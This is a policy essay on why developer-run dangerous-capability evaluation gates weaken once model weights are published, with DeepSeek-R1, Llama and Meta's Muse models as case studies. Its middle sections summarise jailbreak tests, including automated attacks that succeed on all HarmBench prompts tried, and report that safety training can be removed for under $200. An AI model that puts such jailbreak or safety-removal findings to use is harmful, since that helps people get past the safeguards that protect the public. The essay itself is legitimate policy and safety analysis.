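# Near-Frontier Open-Weight Models and the Limits of Developer-Controlled Evaluation Gates

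## The idea that testing can control dangerous capabilities, and what releasing weights takes away

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on computers that its developer controls, and users reach it only through a website, app or API. The strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closed. Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI, publish the weights of their strongest models. Since the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, the best of these have performed about as well as closed models did some months earlier.

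AI safety policy developed around closed models. From 2023, developers and governments began to base it on evaluation gates, rules under which the developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities before release and the results determine who may use the model and how. Dangerous capabilities are abilities that could enable severe harm, chiefly through cyberattacks or biological or chemical weapons. An evaluation gate works only if the developer can act on the results, both at release and for as long as people use the model. A developer that publishes the weights gives up most of its means of doing so.

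### The 2023 proposal, step by step

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) set out the scheme in detail. The group, which included academics and staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, was concerned with very large harms, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They wanted developers to learn whether a model could cause such harm and whether it was inclined to. For deliberate misuse, the capability tests matter most, because the person misusing the model supplies the intent. They listed nine dangerous capabilities a model might have, including finding and exploiting software flaws, helping someone acquire weapons, and spreading copies of itself.

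"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposes, as a rule of thumb, that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that the model itself misbehaves. The developer considers how well the safeguards hold only afterwards, when deciding what to do with a model that has met this threshold.

Before a large training run, the developer tests smaller or older models for warning signs. It repeats the tests at intervals during the run and pauses if the results look bad enough. Before deployment, the company's own staff, outside researchers and independent auditors all test the finished model. The developer then uses a risk assessment to decide whether to deploy the model and with what guardrails. It deploys the model gradually, adding users as evidence of safety accumulates. Throughout deployment,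 it keeps monitoring the model and can "adjust or terminate the deployment" at any time.

In September 2023, Anthropic adopted much of this in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023). The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling pathogens. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better training methods) and also every three months, using thresholds set somewhat below the dangerous level of ability. If a model crossed a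 threshold before the matching protections were ready, Anthropic would pause training. Before deploying a level 3 model, the company had to have world-class experts spend dozens of hours on each topic trying, and failing, to extract significant help towards a catastrophe. A small group of vetted users might get access to a dangerous ability that was inseparable from a useful one, as in some cancer research.

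OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December. It covered cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy, each with four levels of risk from low to critical. In cybersecurity, a model counted as "high" if, given tools, it could develop working demonstrations of valuable exploits against well-defended targets without human intervention. OpenAI would score every model twice, before and after mitigations, and deploy only models whose second score was "medium" or lower.

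OpenAI noted that restricting deployment to trusted parties could be an effective mitigation, so a model with "high" raw capability could get a second score of "medium" because few people had access to it. The second score therefore depends on both the model and who can access it. Publishing the weights removes the access restrictions, which pushes the second score back up towards the first. Under the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI still withholds models that reach its High threshold until it judges the risks sufficiently minimized.

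### What has to be true for a gate to work

Shevlane and colleagues defined deployment as making a model available for use, such as by building it into a product or hosting it on an API. In an appendix, they listed what a developer could change in response to a worrying test result: the number of users, the prohibited uses, the tools the model can reach, whether customers may fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), and how closely the provider monitors its outputs. Nearly all of these are settings of a service, so the proposal depends on the developer continuing to control access after release.

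Relying on testing to control dangerous capabilities also presupposes that the developer can take the model back, because tests miss things. Shevlane and colleagues pointed out that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step made it significantly better. A developer can tolerate missing a capability like this if it can revisit its decision to deploy. Anthropic had a procedure for such cases. If it discovered that a deployed model was more capable than tests had shown, it would stop deployment to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. This procedure works only if users access the model through Anthropic.

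The remaining condition for a restriction to reduce danger is that nobody else offers the same capability unrestricted. A footnote to Anthropic's 2023 policy measured risk against a baseline of existing resources. A model's safety level could come down if dangerous information became more widely available, but other companies' language models did not count towards the baseline. Anthropic wanted to avoid a race to the bottom in which each developer uses the previous one's recklessness to justify its own. This is a defensible rule for a company's own conduct, but it does not stop a malicious user from using another company's model.

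### What the 2023 authors said about open release

Shevlane and colleagues did not discuss publishing weights, and OpenAI set no separate rule for it. Anthropic briefly required that, if a deployment included releasing weights, the expert attackers be free to use them as any downloader could and still get nothing of practical use for causing a catastrophe. It added that passing such a test might be "difficult or impossible", since fine-tuning could remove the safeguards. Much of what Anthropic promised for level 3 was security to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing the weights, and publishing them would defeat the purpose of that security.

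*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a broader policy proposal, appeared two months after the Shevlane paper and shares seven authors with it. It calls open-sourcing potentially "an important public good" but argues for an exception for the most capable models. The paper argues that it is prudent to withhold potentially dangerous capabilities from open release until safe deployment is demonstrably feasible, much as security researchers who find a flaw keep it quiet until the affected company has a patch. It uses the term "proliferation problem" for the difficulty that a capability created by one developer spreads to others through open release, theft or imitation.

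The longest treatment came from Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They accepted that openness in AI had so far done more good than harm, but argued that this would not hold for some models likely to appear soon, which developers should keep closed "at least initially". They objected to relying on pre-release tests because, once the weights are public, anyone with the skill and computing power can disable the safeguards or train in new abilities. A model that behaves safely under restricted access may therefore not stay safe after release. They wanted risk assessments to cover what a model could become after modification, and they proposed alternatives to full release, such as staged release and special access for researchers and auditors. They considered ordinary open-source software a poor guide because volunteers who find a bug in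 a program can usually fix it, whereas flaws in a large model take long to study, often have no simple remedy, and persist in every copy whose owner ignores the update.

### Which safeguards go and which stay

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes degrees of openness, from systems a company uses only internally, through hosted products and APIs, to releases that include weights, data and code. The important change comes when the public can download the weights. Most models that journalists and companies call "open source" are just past that point, since their developers publish the weights but not the training data. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls the step one-directional, because a company can open a closed model whenever it likes but can never close it again. The safety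 organisation Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models itself, so the point does not come only from critics of open release.

System-level safeguards, such as monitoring, classifiers that flag dangerous requests, and account bans, operate outside the model and work only while the developer controls access to it. Model-level safeguards are part of the weights, and the main one is training the model to refuse harmful requests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) makes the same distinction. Releasing the weights permanently removes the developer's system-level safeguards. Refusal training remains, but it is often easy for anyone who has the weights to reverse.

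| Safeguard | While the model is closed | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and classifiers | The developer sees requests and can block them | Private copies run unseen; a company that hosts the model may add its own checks |
| Bans, identity checks, tiers of access | The developer chooses the users | Anyone with a copy is a user |
| Fixes | One update reaches everyone | Each holder of a copy decides whether to install it |
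| Withdrawal | The developer switches the model off | New downloads may stop; existing copies keep working |
| Refusal training | Holds unless a user finds a way around it | Comes with the file; further training can remove it |

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, collect early experiments on how easily safety training can be removed. In one, researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Toh and Jain oppose publishing the weights of frontier models and would give vetted organisations access through hosted services or formal agreements, but their reasoning about tests doesn't depend on that position. A safety evaluation examines one file. After release, other people fine-tune the file, merge it with other models, compress it, or wrap it in software that lets it act by itself, then upload the results for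 others to alter again. Nobody has to test these new versions before using them. Even if the original evaluation was accurate, a reader may learn little from it about the version a criminal is running.

Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also sometimes weaken a model's refusals unintentionally. They add that running and modifying the largest open-weight models takes substantial hardware and expertise, which at the frontier confines the risk mainly to well-resourced actors. This limit depends on the resources required, so a smaller model of equal ability would remove it.

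A developer has little control over a model once copies of its weights circulate, as Meta learned early. In February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a language model whose weights researchers could request on application. Within a week, as Anderljung and colleagues recount, users had posted the weights on several websites in breach of Meta's terms. The outcome was much the same as a general release, which Meta had not intended. The following month a group at Stanford University used LLaMA to build Alpaca, an imitation of ChatGPT that cost less than $600 to train. Stanford later took Alpaca offline over concerns about cost and safety, but the code and instructions for making another one stayed public.

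### Marginal risk, and the case for openness

None of this shows that a given release does harm. Much of what a language model can tell a would-be attacker is also in libraries and on the web, and a release that adds no danger doesn't justify restrictions, even if it can't be reversed. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) therefore argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* for estimating marginal risk, which is how much an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models and older tools such as search engines.

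Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. The analyst identifies a specific threat and the people behind it, establishes how large the risk is without open models, and examines existing defences. The analyst then assesses how much risk open models add and how easily society could defend itself against that added risk, and finally states the assumptions and uncertainties. When Kapoor and colleagues applied this method to seven published studies of misuse, they found six incomplete. They noted that an incomplete study may still be right, but does not by itself demonstrate added risk.

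Two worked examples show that the method can produce different results. Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools, defenders could use the same models, and the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open ones. They reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people made without their consent, because users could tailor open image models to a particular victim and run them on a laptop or phone, and such images had already harmed people.

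Kapoor and colleagues reached their conclusion about cybersecurity in early 2024, and wrote that it assumed better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. By 2026, AISI was describing the release of weights for highly cyber-capable models as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Their method still applies, because it requires a new estimate whenever capabilities change.

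A harder problem is the choice of baseline, which Zhang gives as one reason marginal-risk results can mislead. Anderljung and colleagues thought a capability should count as dangerous only if access to the model significantly increased the risk over what was attainable without it. Under this test, each permissive release makes the next one easier to justify. Every model in a series could pass because it adds only a little risk to its predecessor's, even if the series as a whole adds a lot. Anthropic's footnote avoids this by leaving rivals' models out of the comparison, but that sometimes means restricting what anyone can get elsewhere. Neither baseline is simply correct, since Anderljung's suits the question of what one release will change and Anthropic's suits the question of what a whole industry of such releases will change.

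Open-weight models have benefits that closed access cannot fully supply, and these have to be weighed against any remaining risk. A hospital or a bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending confidential data to anyone. AISI adds that no provider can alter or retire the model while people are using it. This also helps scientists, who cannot repeat experiments on closed models that developers have withdrawn, as they regularly do. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires access to the weights. Tse and colleagues mention that open models can serve languages that commercial developers neglect, and that network defenders can adapt them to their own systems without depending on a few suppliers. Kapoor and colleagues particularly emphasize the distribution of power, because one company decides for everybody what a closed model may say and do.

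Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that the benefits of open weights are limited. Weights alone do not reveal the training data, so some research on bias is still not possible. Developers of open models usually lack the user feedback that helps improve closed ones. Open weights also will not reduce a few firms' control over specialised chips. The researchers warned that their framework cannot be used to decide whether to release a model, because it does not provide a way to weigh the benefits against the risk.

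### Two ways for a gate to fail

The most obvious failure is that the developer of an open-weight model has no gate. It publishes the weights without testing for dangerous capabilities, or it tests but ignores the result when deciding whether to publish. Better conduct by that one developer would help, because it could test the model and withhold the weights.

A gate can also work as designed and still fail to keep a dangerous capability out of public hands. For example, a closed developer might find such a capability in its new model, restrict access to vetted users, and monitor them well, only for a different company to publish weights with the same capability months later. Better testing by the first developer would not have prevented this, and withdrawing its own model would now achieve nothing. The second company may also have acted carefully, running its own tests and concluding that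 its release added little to what was already on the market.

In such a case, the restriction gives defenders time. During this interval, which AISI calls preparation time, defenders with access to the best closed systems can find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without the safeguards. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues observed that other developers commonly reproduced or improved on newly announced results within one to two years. AISI now measures the interval in months for cybersecurity. The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors", a subject the first version covered mostly in a footnote.

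## DeepSeek-R1, January 2025

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, announced DeepSeek-R1 in a release note on 20 January 2025 and described its performance as "on par with OpenAI-o1" (DeepSeek, 2025). OpenAI had released a preview of o1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before it answers, in September 2024. Users could reach o1 only through services that OpenAI controlled, whereas DeepSeek published R1's weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, alter and sell the work and lists no forbidden uses. DeepSeek also allowed users to train other models on R1's answers.

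DeepSeek built R1 by training its existing model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, mainly with reinforcement learning. The model attempted problems with checkable answers, and an automatic system rewarded it for getting them right. This stage cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek's technical paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), compares R1 with the December 2024 version of o1. The last column of the table gives the scores of a smaller model released alongside R1.

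| Benchmark | R1 | o1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 97.3% | 96.4% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) | 71.5% | 75.7% | 62.1% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 | 1,691 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 49.2% | 48.9% | not reported |
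| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 30.1% | 47.0% | not reported |

DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China, so the two models may not have been tested under the same conditions. Anthropic's tests gave similar results, however. In *Questions for the Record*, written answers to a US House committee, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) reported that R1 was competitive with American models in mathematics but behind them on scientific questions.

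The full R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs a server with several specialised chips. DeepSeek also released six smaller distilled models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. It made them by fine-tuning existing open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, on 800,000 example answers produced with the help of R1. The 32-billion-parameter version came within about seven points of R1 in competition mathematics. The difficulty of running the largest open-weight models, which Tse and colleagues point out, therefore offered less protection than R1's size suggested, at least for skills that distil as well as mathematics.

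### What DeepSeek tested

The January paper has no section on safety and reports no results from tests of dangerous capabilities. It says that the last stage of training rewarded harmless answers as well as helpful ones, and that R1 lost some points on a Chinese factual benchmark because this training made it decline certain questions. The six distilled models did not go through that stage. Clark wrote in September 2025 that DeepSeek still had no published policy requiring dangerous-capability tests and had not disclosed what testing, if any, it did before release. DeepSeek may have run some tests privately, but nobody outside the company could take the results into account.

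A peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper appeared in *Nature* on 17 September 2025, almost eight months after the model's release. By then, people had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from the model hub Hugging Face, according to Scientific American. DeepSeek had added details about the model's safety in response to the reviewers. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, called the review "a very welcome precedent", saying that it is very hard to judge whether such systems pose risks if developers do not share this kind of information.

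The expanded paper describes a filter that DeepSeek runs on its chat service. The filter checks each conversation against a list of keywords and passes any match to another model, DeepSeek-V3, which judges the answer against written safety standards. The service can then retract the answer. The filter is a system-level safeguard, so people who download R1 do not get it. DeepSeek tested R1 both with and without the filter.

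For its main test, the company wrote 1,120 questions in Chinese and English on subjects including discrimination, crime, self-harm and family ethics. It then combined such questions with prompts from a collection of 2,232 jailbreaks, which are written to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the answers.

| Model | Unsafe answers to direct questions | Unsafe answers with a jailbreak |
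|---|---|---|
| R1 without the filter | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with the filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

The figures for the closed models include any filters their developers ran, so they should be compared with R1's second row, which also includes a filter. The first row shows R1 as downloaded, without one. DeepSeek wrote that R1 "performs exceptionally well" on questions about illegal and criminal behaviour, but that is true only of the filtered service, where 6.6% of answers to these questions were unsafe. Without the filter the rate was 28.9%, the worst of any model in the comparison. DeepSeek acknowledged that open models are more exposed to jailbreaks because local copies lack such a filter, and it advised developers to add one. A company building a customer-service product has good reason to do so, but someone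 who wants help with a crime does not.

An essay on Springer Nature's community site, *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, called the safety evaluation very thorough but objected that its tests were all static, while real attackers look for new ways around safeguards. A more basic limitation is that DeepSeek measured whether answers broke a content standard, but not whether R1 could help a novice make a pathogen or carry out a cyberattack, which is the information an evaluation gate requires. The safety report also didn't test what R1 could do after being fine-tuned for harm.

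### The first tests by outsiders

Singer, Karbasi and colleagues, at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania, published a test of R1 on 31 January, eleven days after the release. They drew 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests, and used a program to search for a jailbreak for each one. They set R1's temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from its answers, and people checked the results. The program found a working jailbreak for each of the 50 prompts, and the assessment cost less than $50.

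The attack succeeded on 26% of prompts against o1 and 36% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Capacity's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*, but on 96% against Meta's Llama 3.1, another open-weight model, as Futurism reported. Singer and colleagues suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have damaged R1's safety mechanisms. They did not test this, and Llama's score is evidence against it, since Meta had not trained Llama 3.1 in that way. Cisco sells guardrails for AI systems, and the post recommended that businesses buy such products from third parties, but the basic finding is credible because DeepSeek later reported an unsafe rate of 85.9% in its own jailbreak test.

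The Cisco test counted an attack as successful if R1 complied. Singer and colleagues did not report whether the answers were correct or would have been useful to a criminal. HarmBench also covers a broad range of content. SecurityWeek lists both chemical weapons and copyright violations among its categories, and DeepSeek blamed R1's poor HarmBench score partly on R1 writing out song lyrics. Cisco researchers have since become more cautious about such success rates. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) found that models rank differently when tested with conversations of several turns than with single prompts, and warned that a success rate from single prompts may be an insufficient basis for safety decisions.

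Anthropic's test was closer to a dangerous-capability evaluation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it in an interview with the journalist Jordan Schneider on 5 February 2025 (Schneider (2025), *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*). Anthropic asks models for information about biological weapons that is not on Google or easy to find in textbooks. Amodei said DeepSeek's model did worse than basically any other that Anthropic had tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing the information. A correct answer to such a question would be evidence of capability, but Amodei did not say how many questions Anthropic asked or how accurate the answers were, and he criticised the lack of refusals. He also said he did not think current models were "literally dangerous in this way".

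Clark's answers to Congress contain the only figures. In May 2025 DeepSeek released an updated version, R1-0528, and Anthropic gave it 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons that specialists had rated as concerning. R1-0528 refused four. Two of Anthropic's own Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12, so they still answered about half. Clark concluded that the R1 models did not have capabilities that would create "materially new national security risks". Anthropic's criticism of R1 warrants some caution because the company competes with DeepSeek, was lobbying for tighter controls on chip exports to China, and did not publish the questions. Its conclusion that R1 was not yet dangerous is easier to believe because it ran against Anthropic's interests.

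METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI models carry out long tasks unaided, published the most detailed capability test in March. In METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025), R1 attempted 76 tasks in areas such as cyberattack, AI research and self-replication. It had an even chance of completing a task that took a human expert about 35 minutes, which was slightly better than o1-preview and much worse than the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a separate set of AI research problems, R1 did about as well as GPT-4o, an older model without o1's reasoning training. METR makes its tasks easier than a real attack or escape, so a low score is good evidence that a model is not dangerous, but a high score would not prove that it is.

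METR's *Evaluation reports* lists its DeepSeek tests as "No company involvement", while most of its tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are listed as partnerships. Open weights make independent testing easier, since METR could run R1 on a third party's servers without asking DeepSeek. But METR warned that it had made only a moderate effort to bring out R1's full ability. Less than a week of adjusting the software around the model had noticeably improved its performance. METR expected further training for such tasks to help too, and anyone with the weights can attempt it.

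For a downloadable model, capabilities matter more than refusals, because refusals last only until someone removes them. Users soon had uncensored versions of R1 to choose from. Even if R1 had refused every one of Cisco's prompts, the people most likely to misuse it would have needed to do somewhat more work.

### Did R1 break the premise?

The 2023 proposals relied on the companies that could build the most capable models to test them. By Amodei's count, three to five companies, all American, could build models at or near the frontier before R1. Several had made voluntary commitments, and one law could in principle have bound them all. DeepSeek had not joined those commitments, was beyond the reach of American law, and released R1's weights for anyone to download. In December 2024 it had signed the voluntary AI Safety Commitments of China's AI Industry Alliance, which include red-teaming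 of models, but these gave outsiders no way to hold back a release. If OpenAI had decided in September 2024 that o1's reasoning ability was too dangerous for general use, anyone could still have downloaded a similar model four months later. DeepSeek had also published its training method, so even if the weights had been successfully recalled, other companies could have made their own. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told *Nature* that almost all the year's research on reinforcement learning in language models might have drawn on R1 in some way.

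This argument is right that an open-weight release can bypass other developers' gates. No other company's safety policy could have stopped DeepSeek, and nobody outside DeepSeek had a say in the release. The argument is weaker as an account of what R1 itself made available. OpenAI was selling o1 to the public at the time, so no gate was holding back the ability that R1 reproduced. R1 lacked o1's monitoring and most of its refusals, but how much those safeguards matter depends on how much harm the underlying model can do, and outside tests found little that was new.

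If DeepSeek had adopted Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy word for word, R1 would probably have passed that too. Amodei said in February that Anthropic was still at level 2 of the policy, below the level at which a model could substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic's models at level 2 included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had outperformed R1 in METR's tests. R1's release showed that a developer could bypass the evaluation gates, but not that a dangerous capability had been released as a result.

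The public learned that R1 was probably safe to release only after DeepSeek had released it. Cisco's results came eleven days after the release, Amodei's remarks sixteen days after it, and METR's report more than six weeks after it. If any of them had revealed a serious danger, nobody could have withdrawn the model.

### How people read the release in 2025

Amodei thought that people were "way overreacting". He saw R1 as a good model that fit the industry's years-long trend of falling costs, and thought the news was that a Chinese company had joined the leading group. He called the availability of the weights mostly a red herring. He told Schneider that security depends on how powerful a model is. A weak model is harmless whoever has it, but a very powerful one should not reach China, whether by theft or by release. His view is consistent with the outside tests of R1, but it postpones the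 problem. Amodei expected that models might become dangerous later that year or the next, and DeepSeek would then be free to publish those as well.

He proposed slowing DeepSeek down. American companies could accept common safety rules because one government could enforce them, but he saw no comparable authority over both the United States and China. He therefore wanted export controls on chips to preserve an American lead of up to two years, and developers might use six months of it to make their own models safe. Under this plan, evaluation gates would be useful only while the lead lasted. Some Chinese commentators saw the plan as self-interested. One, translated in ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek*, agreed that AI safety was important but warned against using it "as a shield to enforce technological hegemony".

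In Congress, the question was whether the government could do the testing that DeepSeek had not shown it was doing. After a hearing in June 2025, Representative Haley Stevens asked Clark how to require or encourage safety evaluations of foreign models before they spread on American platforms, and whether open-source models might need licences. Clark did not address licensing, but asked for stricter chip controls and a stronger CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, which would examine models for dangerous capabilities "before widespread deployment". CAISI can test a foreign open-weight model before its release only if the developer shares the weights early. Otherwise it has to wait until the weights are public. CAISI published its report on DeepSeek's models in September 2025, eight months after R1 was released.

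The difficulty extended beyond DeepSeek and American policy. Tse and colleagues based their framework on an earlier one by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Lab, and found that many of its protocols also assumed the developer could restrict access, monitor use or undo a release. They recommend that developers of open-weight models set lower warning thresholds than closed developers do, because open-weight developers cannot rely on later safeguards to reduce the risk.

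## Llama and Qwen: how two developers decided what to release

Meta (2025) published its own gate, the *Frontier AI Framework*, two weeks after DeepSeek released R1. Meta was then the best-known Western publisher of open weights, through its Llama models, and had promised such a policy when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, kept publishing weights without a comparably detailed public rule. Both companies still ended up releasing the weights of some capable models while selling access to their best ones.

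### What Meta promised in 2025

Meta started from six catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent. Three involved cybersecurity: a model breaking into a well-defended corporate network from start to finish, finding and exploiting critical flaws in popular software before defenders could patch them, and running long scams on a scale that damages the economy. The other three involved chemical and biological weapons, and ranged from people with little skill making known agents to well-resourced experts developing new ones. For each outcome, Meta described at least one threat scenario, meaning an essential step toward the harm, and gave examples of the abilities a model would need to carry it out.

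Meta first tests whether a model has those abilities. If it does, Meta tests how much the model would help an attacker, sometimes through an uplift study, which compares people with the model to a control group without it. Meta rates a model that gives no significant uplift as moderate risk and may release it. A model that gives significant uplift but doesn't make a whole scenario possible is rated high risk, and Meta does not release it unless mitigations lower the risk. A model that would "uniquely enable" a scenario is rated critical, and Meta stops developing it if it can't mitigate the risk.

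Meta used "uniquely enable" to mean that the scenario would not occur without this particular model. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, objected that it was unclear how to apply "uniquely" if another model would enable the same harm. Under a literal reading, if two companies each published a model able to carry out the same attack, neither model would uniquely enable it.

The high rating does not use the word but has a similar gap. Meta defined the control group in an uplift study as people with access to textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models", a baseline Anthropic had rejected in 2023. Once any company had published a model that helped with an attack, a Meta model offering the same help would show little uplift.

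Two other features made the gate hard to check from outside. Meta applied the framework only to models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones, so a near-frontier model might never come under it. Meta also acknowledged in a footnote that the science of evaluation could not yet supply definitive numbers for uplift. Experts would advise and senior managers would approve the final assessment, so no published score could show that a model should have failed.

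### What Meta reported about Llama

Meta ran its most informative tests of an open-weight model before the framework existed. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), published with Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, describes two experiments with human participants. In one, 62 internal volunteers, half of them experienced in offensive security, attempted a simulated hacking challenge with the internet, then a similar one with both the internet and the model. Neither the novices nor the experts did significantly better with the model.

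In the other experiment, teams of two had six hours to plan a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had Llama with web search, relevant scientific papers and the ability to run code. Specialists scored the plans for qualities such as scientific accuracy and likelihood of success, and Meta found no significant uplift from Llama.

Unlike DeepSeek's safety tests of R1, these experiments addressed the question an evaluation gate is meant to settle. But Meta published its conclusions without the underlying scores, so readers could not tell how large an effect the studies might have missed. It also reported no trial with a version of Llama fine-tuned to help with attacks.

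Llama 4 followed in April 2025, two months after the framework, but Meta disclosed less about it and gave the public weaker evidence than it had before the framework existed. In the model card, Meta mentioned expert-designed tests on chemical and biological weapons, and tests of whether the models could automate cyberattacks and exploit software flaws. It concluded that the models did not plausibly enable catastrophic cyber outcomes, but gave no scores for either set of tests.

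### Why Muse Spark stayed closed

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had defended open release on commercial and safety grounds. In remarks quoted in Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*, he argued that publishing any one model "isn't giving away a massive advantage" in a competitive field. He also thought that if everyone had similar models, institutions with more computing power could keep bad actors in check. By July 2025 he was more guarded, writing that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

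In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, and kept the weights private. Fortune (2026) reported Meta's claim that its new methods could match Llama 4 Maverick's abilities with less than a tenth of the compute. Meta had also rewritten its safety policy as the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

| Rating | 2025 framework | 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
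| Moderate | No significant uplift; release | Could not substantially contribute to a threat scenario; deploy |
| High | Significant uplift; do not release | Deployment could substantially contribute; deploy only if mitigations reduce the risk to moderate |
| Critical | Would uniquely enable a scenario; stop development | Continued development could substantially contribute, or deployment could uniquely enable a scenario; proceed only with sufficient mitigations |

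"Substantially contribute" is an easier standard for a model to meet than "uniquely enable", so it makes the gate stricter. Both frameworks cover only "net new" outcomes, which people cannot already bring about with existing tools. In 2026 Meta also changed this baseline to existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI", so an outcome can now count as net new even if other companies' released models already make it possible.

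The new framework also includes some numerical thresholds. For example, a model counts as moderate risk in cybersecurity if it scores below 75% in every category of simple hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each challenge. For open-weight releases, Meta committed to assuming that an adversary can train the model further, and to doing such training itself to estimate how capable the model could become. This directly addresses the weakness of testing only the published weights.

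Muse Spark did not pass without protections. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta rated the unprotected model as high risk for chemical and biological weapons because it could not rule out a material contribution to the threat scenarios. Meta lowered the rating to moderate after adding refusals, systems to detect and deter persistent misuse, and monitoring of users' behaviour over time. The deployed system declined 98% of requests in BioTIER, a test that covers information useful for making biological weapons. Meta approved Muse Spark only for use within its own assistant, Meta AI, where it could apply all of these protections. Cybersecurity was less of a concern. Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the hacking challenges in the Cybench benchmark, compared with 93.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

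Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, connected the tests to the decision about the weights. Telecomlive's *Meta's highest paid employee Alexandr Wang 'admits' the company's previous AI policy* reports that he told Bloomberg the model had "triggered some high risk areas" during early training, particularly in biology. This is a specific result that would have changed the decision under Meta's own rules, and Meta published no such result about Llama.

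It is less clear how much the decision protected anyone. Meta also tested Muse Spark and three unnamed open-source models on the bottlenecks that would-be attackers face. The best of the three scored 56.3 on biological threats, above Muse Spark's 50.0, and tied with it at 92.0 on the practical execution of an attack. Muse Spark led on chemical threats, 66.7 to 53.3. These scores suggest that much of the ability Meta was holding back was already available for download, though they don't measure how much a model helps a real attacker. Under the 2025 framework, with existing AI models in the control group, Muse Spark might have looked acceptable to release.

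### The weights that Meta released later in 2026

Meta returned to open release on 10 August, when it published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a family of models small enough for a laptop and distilled from Muse Spark. Meta also promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market, according to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026).

Meta had better models by the time it kept the promise. It launched Muse Spark 1.3 at the start of September and would not say whether it would open the weights (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). On 12 October, it introduced a stronger series that customers could use through an API and a coding product (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). Three days later, it released the open version of Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*,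 2026).

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, more than R1, yet Meta adapted it to run on two Apple desktop computers. Hardware is becoming a weaker barrier to using the largest open-weight models. Meta gave the model extra safety training because of the risks of open weights, and announced that it had met the framework's thresholds for release. When the weights became available, the model card gave detailed results, but Meta had not yet published the full evaluation report.

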